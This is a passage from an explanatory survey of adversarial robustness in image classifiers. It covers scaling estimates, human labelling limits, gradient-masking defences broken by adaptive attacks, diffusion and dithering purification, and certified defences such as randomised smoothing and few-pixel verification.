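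Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that training a network to match people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors then in use. That is up to a billion times the computation used to train their own best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. The exact figures are unreliable because the estimate extends a curve far beyond its data, which cover one family of networks and one dataset, and a second formula put the remaining loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48. But even if the estimate is off by a large factor, more computation alone would still be an impractical solution.

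### Why the plateau may not be the network's fault

In Bartoldson and colleagues' small labelling study, the three team members also failed to recognise some attacked pictures, which makes a limit of 90% less surprising. On the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the best network, their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the same pictures before the attack. Assuming they would have recognised every picture the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

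A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned, say, a horse into something that looked like another animal. The rest were too unclear to identify.

| | All attacked pictures | Valid pictures only |
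|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid pictures raises the scores of both networks and people, but networks still score 17 points lower. Flawed test pictures therefore make 100% an unrealistic expectation, but they don't explain why networks do so much worse than people.

The match between the plateau and the human score is suggestive at most, because the human score comes from only three people and depends on pictures made to fool one network. A more robust network would force the attack to make different changes, which might make more of the pictures invalid. The attack also never targeted the people. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend attacks that keep the original object recognisable, instead of relying on a fixed limit to ensure this.

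Progress on CIFAR-10 since then has been slow, as they predicted. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000. But the forecast covers only WideResNets, and network design also matters, since the smaller transformer beat a WideResNet with three times as many weights. On ImageNet, where the earlier networks were small by current standards, increasing network size has helped more. The billion-weight network beat the previous record by 11.4 points.

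### Protection against other kinds of change

Adversarial training has to set a limit on the changes it defends against, but an attacker can ignore that limit. The best evidence on how far the protection carries over to other changes comes from ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their networks only against L-infinity changes, then tested them against changes with an L2 size of up to 2 and changes with an L1 size (the sum of all the changes) of up to 75. The largest network labelled 70.4% of pictures correctly under the L2 changes and 46.7% under the L1 changes, about 14 and 13 points more than the best earlier networks trained only against L-infinity changes.

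The difference between 70.4% and 46.7% makes sense given how each kind of change can be distributed across the picture. An L2 change of size 2, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, moves each value by only 1.3/255, which is well within the limit used in training. An L1 change of 75 spread the same way would move each value by about an eighth of one brightness level. To do any damage, the L1 attacker has to concentrate the change on a few values and move them far beyond the training limit.

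These results are also relevant to attacks that change only a few pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of a pixel's three colour values can move by at most 1. Any one-pixel change therefore has an L2 size of at most 1.73, which is inside the L2 limit, and any 25-pixel change has an L1 size of at most 75, which is inside the L1 limit. If the tests found every weakness, about 70% of pictures would be safe from any one-pixel change, and about 47% from any 25-pixel change. For comparison, changing 50 pixels fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on about 94% of the pictures it had classified correctly. But the tests used general attacks, and an attack designed to pick individual pixels might find failures they missed, so testing the network against one would give better evidence.

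On CIFAR-10, however, successful one-pixel attacks typically exceed both of the usual limits, so a high score at 8/255 can't show whether a network would resist them.

The choice of network can affect how well protection carries over to kinds of change not used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that networks became noticeably more robust when a few convolutional layers replaced the step that cuts a picture into patches. These networks also held the previous best results against kinds of change they had not been trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing every model against several kinds of change, since a good score on one can hide a serious weakness to another.

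Adversarial training protects less well against changes that alter the whole look of a picture. It did little against the small rotations and shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when they laid translucent geometric patterns over half of a ResNet50's training pictures. This made the network robust to patterns with new structures, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people, choosing among ten classes, recognised more than 93% of the objects even under the strongest patterns.

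Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing models on visible changes such as these patterns, damaged pictures and drawings. The average attack success rate was about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data and about 13 points lower for models ten times as large. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. One family, DINOv2, did better than several models trained on far more pictures, perhaps because its data were more carefully chosen.

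### Do robust networks divide the world as people do?

Some earlier findings suggested that adversarial training makes networks more like human vision. For example, perturbations made with robust networks change what people see more than those made with ordinary networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of this idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using pictures that robust networks classify differently from one another.

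The experiment used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, in all six possible pairs. For each pair, a program searched for pictures that one network would confidently classify as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. It adjusted the input of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like forms and not just noise. Eight classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture and no time limit.

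| Predictor of a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures built with it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures built with the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

On pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the four networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Unclear pictures therefore don't explain the networks' low scores.

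Part of the first row follows from the design. Each answer matches exactly one of the two networks used to make the picture, so the average over the four had to be about 50%. But the design didn't require each of the four to score about 50%. If one of them had classified pictures as people do, people's answers would have matched it on nearly all of its pictures, and a simulation by Reznik and colleagues put its score at 85.5% to 87.9%. The 17 other networks are a fairer test of ordinary disagreement, since the pictures weren't built to mislead them. These networks agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, and the more robust ones agreed with people no more often than the rest.

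These results are compatible with adversarial training having succeeded at its own task. It trains a network to keep its label within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures lie outside those regions, where the training doesn't specify the right label. The class regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured are consistent with this, since even the most robust of their 18 networks confidently assigned classes to vast numbers of pictures that no person would put in them. A few classes in the most robust networks were an exception. Their regions had the fewest dimensions, and pictures sampled from them began to look like the right object.

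## Which other defences hold up, and what can be proved?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to adversarial training, and most failed soon after publication, usually because they relied on gradient masking. A defence can only resist attack if it moves the decision boundary further from the images. Many defences left the boundary where it was and made the gradient useless, so the usual attacks could no longer find images that crossed the boundary. Defensive distillation, an early example, caused the gradient to round to zero.

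### Masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to resist attackers who know the network's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the attack limits set in each defence's original paper. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood.

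| What spoils the gradient | Example | How the attack gets round it | Accuracy in the inventors' tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden steps | Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Replace each step with a ramp when computing slopes | 80% | 30% |
| Randomness | Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0.0% |
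| A very long computation | PixelDefend, which redraws the picture with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | Use a simple stand-in for the redrawing when computing slopes | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 flips one digit. The code's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient. The inventors wrote a substitute attack that worked on the codes. Under that attack, with changes limited to about 8/255, accuracy was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

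Their own results contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on another network lowered the accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did. An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so a white-box attack that does worse is probably a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list other signs: a one-step attack beats one with many steps, a larger limit doesn't help the attacker, or random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

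The new attack ran the real encoding on the forward pass but replaced each step with a ramp on the backward pass to get a usable slope. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), lowered accuracy to 0% for the network with the encoding alone and to 30% for the version that was also adversarially trained. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same limit, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. The network with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack, which did not prepare it for stronger ones.

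### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

The rule that followed was to test every defence with an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works and limited only by the threat model.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences included some kind of adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them without needing new techniques. In many cases, the researchers who proposed the defence had reused someone else's attack on an older defence without adapting it to their own.

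One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest tenth of each layer's outputs and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture altered which outputs were kept, so the loss changed abruptly and its slope at any one point was little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these changes by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around the picture before each step of their attack. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

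Another defence tried to detect attacked pictures by adding noise and measuring how the classifier's scores changed. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time with altered pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class and stayed steady under noise.

No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

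### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

Purification puts a cleaning step in front of an ordinary classifier. This is attractive because it needs no retraining and isn't tied to one kind of perturbation. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure, which first adds random noise to the picture:

noisy picture = √α · picture + √(1 − α) · noise

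A diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and the classifier labels the result. With α at 0.9, the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use, a change of 8 brightness levels is about 0.06, so the noise should mask it. The noise has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation without erasing the object.

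On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, about five points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Later tests gave a much lower figure for DiffPure.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| PGD with better gradients, 8/255 | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
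| AutoAttack with corrected gradients, 8/255, majority of ten cleanings | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| The same, but all ten cleanings must give the right label | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Smooth changes with a limit on visible difference, majority of 128 cleanings | 3.13% | Kassis and colleagues |

The first correction concerned the gradient. Backpropagation through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues had reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this reconstruction gave the attack misleading gradients. They instead computed gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning process and averaged them over 20 draws of the noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) reached almost the same result, 46.88%, with a different method.

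BPDA would have missed the problem, since DiffPure still scores 81.45% when an attacker treats the cleaning step as if it did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that ignoring blurring or JPEG compression barely weakens the attack because they leave a picture nearly as it was, whereas a diffusion model restructures even unaltered pictures.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected further errors in the gradient code of earlier studies and also objected to their scoring. Because the noise is random, DiffPure may label the same picture correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. If cleaning fails on 10% of tries, an attacker who can submit the picture ten times succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. Some of the fall to 17.19% comes from a stricter scoring rule, so the majority vote is the fairer comparison with an ordinary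 classifier. DiffPure's majority-vote score of 39.45% is far below what adversarial training achieves. These tests used only 256 pictures and a larger classifier than the first two rows of the table.

The attack in the last row uses a different threat model. It replaces the 8/255 limit with a limit on LPIPS, a neural network's measure of visible difference, and spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which noise doesn't easily hide. It also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%. This result shows vulnerability to changes outside the usual limits, but doesn't measure robustness within them.

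DiffPure's resistance seems to come more from randomness than from cleaning. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that such systems evade the attacker's best directions by chance and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely restores the original picture and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

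Newer purifiers also appear weak against attackers with full gradients. MimicDiffusion, which builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, reportedly kept 92.67% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had left out the gradient through the guide, and that including it reduced accuracy to 25.78% by majority vote. *FlowPure* (2025) compares several purifiers, including its own, and reports that none is effective against an attacker with full gradients. Accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100.

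### Dithering

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tried a cleaning step that needs much less computation and is based on an old printing technique. Floyd–Steinberg dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. For example, suppose a row of pixels is at 0.66, the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and we count only the share of the error (7/16) that goes to the right. The first pixel rounds to 0.5, leaving an error of 0.16, which raises the next pixel to 0.73. That also rounds to 0.5, and its error raises the third pixel to 0.76, which rounds to 1. Dithering preserves the average brightness but may remove the fine detail of a perturbation. A blur then smooths the speckle.

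They put this step before DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, and limited the attacks to 3/255. They ran PGD, a variant with momentum called MI-FGSM, and SIA, which averages gradients over randomly distorted copies so that the perturbation survives processing. In another test, the attacker knew about the dithering and passed the gradient straight through the rounding step, as BPDA does. The figures are classification accuracies on a set of everyday photographs.

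| Step before the classifier | No attack | PGD | SIA | SIA, attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% | – |
| Mirror flip | 94.76% | 31.45% | 1.18% | – |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Diffusion model, high noise | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% | – |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

Dithering reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures much less than the diffusion model does, but the evidence that it resists attack is weaker. Swapping left and right raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 31%, yet a flip doesn't protect against an attacker who knows about it, because they can attack the flipped picture. The PGD column mainly measures how poorly a perturbation survives a change the attacker didn't expect.

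The informed attack also looks too weak. It lowered the accuracy of the model defended by blurring alone by only 2.4 points. A blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attack that included it should do far more damage. In one setting, where the attacker rounded the picture at every step, even the undefended model scored 91.61%. Belousov and colleagues think constant rounding hampers the attack, and they report the worst case over all settings. But every attack they report follows gradients. The break of k-Winners-Take-All suggests also testing attacks that average the gradient over many nearby pictures and attacks that search by querying the whole defended system. Until someone runs these tests, 77.33% is a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack.

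### Randomised smoothing: a proof by vote

A certificate ends this contest for the changes it covers, because it is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label of a given picture. The method that works best on large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this vote can't change within an L2 distance of

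R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is

0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

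The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Changing the picture moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The top label loses votes fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to that move. In that case, a move of length d leaves the label with a share of Φ(1.28 − d/0.25), which is 74% at d = 0.16 and 50% at d = 0.32. Every other classifier with the same vote shares on the original picture does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on the network's weights or design.

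Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them from samples, usually 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and uses a conservative lower bound for p₁. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the lower bound for p₁ would be 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at this noise level. More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to classify.

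Diffusion models have been more useful for certification than for purification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 limit of 0.5. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, used a diffusion model itself as the classifier and certified over 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an L2 limit of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. These certified accuracies are among the highest published. They count only pictures that the system also labels correctly.

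An L2 limit of 0.5 is small on ImageNet. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, it moves each value by a third of one brightness level. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit would have to be 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255 per value.

Other methods prove L-infinity robustness directly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, built networks in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, each score moves by at most 8/255, so a top score that leads by more than 16/255 stays on top. The proof is exact and needs no sampling, but the best network had a certified accuracy of only 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under the strongest standard attacks. Some of the difference may be real robustness that nobody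 can yet prove, but the attacks may also have missed weaknesses in the adversarially trained networks.

Kassis and colleagues object that certifying a picture takes thousands of samples, which is too slow for many uses, and that a change can exceed the certified radius and still be invisible.

### Certificates for a few changed pixels

A one-pixel change can be too large for an L2 certificate to cover, but it leaves every other pixel unchanged. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses this fact by hiding most of the picture at random instead of adding noise. The classifier labels many copies of the picture, each with a different small set of visible pixels, and the method returns the most common label.

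If each copy of a CIFAR-10 picture keeps 75 of the 1,024 pixels, a given pixel is visible in 7.3% of the copies. An attacker who changes that pixel can affect only those copies' votes. If the top label's true share of the votes is above 57.3%, it keeps more than half of them whatever the pixel's new colour is, so no other label can overtake it.

With more changed pixels, the chance that a copy shows at least one of them rises, and so does the share of votes that the certificate requires:

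| Pixels changed | Copies that show at least one | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | No certificate possible |

Keeping fewer pixels lowers these thresholds but gives the classifier less information. With 25 visible pixels, a vote share of 52.4% is enough against a one-pixel change. As in randomised smoothing, the program has to estimate the true share from samples and allow for error. Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test digits against any change to eight pixels. The certificate covers any choice of pixels and colours, so it rules out the one-pixel attack on those digits. However, it applies only to the voting system, not to the same classifier when it labels whole pictures directly.

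Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) addressed ordinary classifiers in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*. Their tool, Calzone, either proves that no change to t pixels can alter the label or finds one that does. Checking every combination is impractical, since an MNIST digit has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. But if a network withstands every change to a set of ten pixels, it also withstands every change to the 120 sets of three inside it. Calzone therefore chooses larger sets that together include every set of t pixels, and passes each to an existing verifier, which computes bounds on the network's scores over all possible values of those pixels. When the verifier can't prove a set safe, Calzone splits it into smaller ones.

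Most proofs covering changes to up to five pixels took a few minutes, and the hardest took a few hours. Unlike a vote over samples, these proofs have no statistical error. However, each proof covers only one picture, and the networks were small by current standards. Researchers have not scaled exact verification to the large encoders inside multimodal models.

### Certificates for rotation and changes of meaning

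Rotating a picture changes far more pixel values than any of these certificates allow, but the changes all depend on one number, the angle. Testing many angles can find errors but can't prove that there are none, because the classifier may fail at an angle between two tested ones. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) divided the range of angles into short intervals. For each interval, they computed limits on every pixel's value and passed these to a verifier.

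Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) used smoothing to certify classifiers against rotation in *TSS*. Their method certifies a picture at many closely spaced angles, then bounds how far the picture at any angle in between can be from the nearest of these samples. If that distance is never more than 0.2 and every sample has a certified radius of 0.32 for the same label, the proof covers the whole range. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of pictures for every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way.

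These proofs cover rotating a flat image in its own plane, but not rotating the object in depth, because no formula can derive the newly visible surfaces from the original pixels.

Changes of meaning, such as a different shape, style or setting, are harder still to write as a formula. Earlier methods used an image generator's internal code for the change, which required training data for each kind of variation. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use captions instead. A model of the CLIP type matches pictures with captions by turning both into vectors of length 1, called embeddings. Two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in this space. The method splits the picture's vector into a part of length r inside the plane and a remainder z, then rotates only the first part:

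γ(φ) = r · (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and the angle φ sets how strongly the picture expresses the new property. Each label's score is then a sine wave in φ plus a constant. The angles at which two labels tie can be solved for exactly, so the method can divide the whole range into intervals where the label stays the same. On a scale from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (the full change), one picture of a gyoza keeps its label until 0.77 in a change towards "triangular", when it becomes "samosa", and until 0.63 in a change towards "soft", when it becomes "dumplings".

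The proof is exact for this path through the embedding space, but it doesn't cover photographs. Yang and colleagues assume that the match between two vectors measures how strongly a picture has a property, and they support the link to real pictures with experiments. A photograph of a more triangular gyoza might produce a vector off the path. The proof also leaves out the encoder that turns a picture into a vector, so an attacker who changes a few pixel values could move the vector to a point the certificate doesn't cover.
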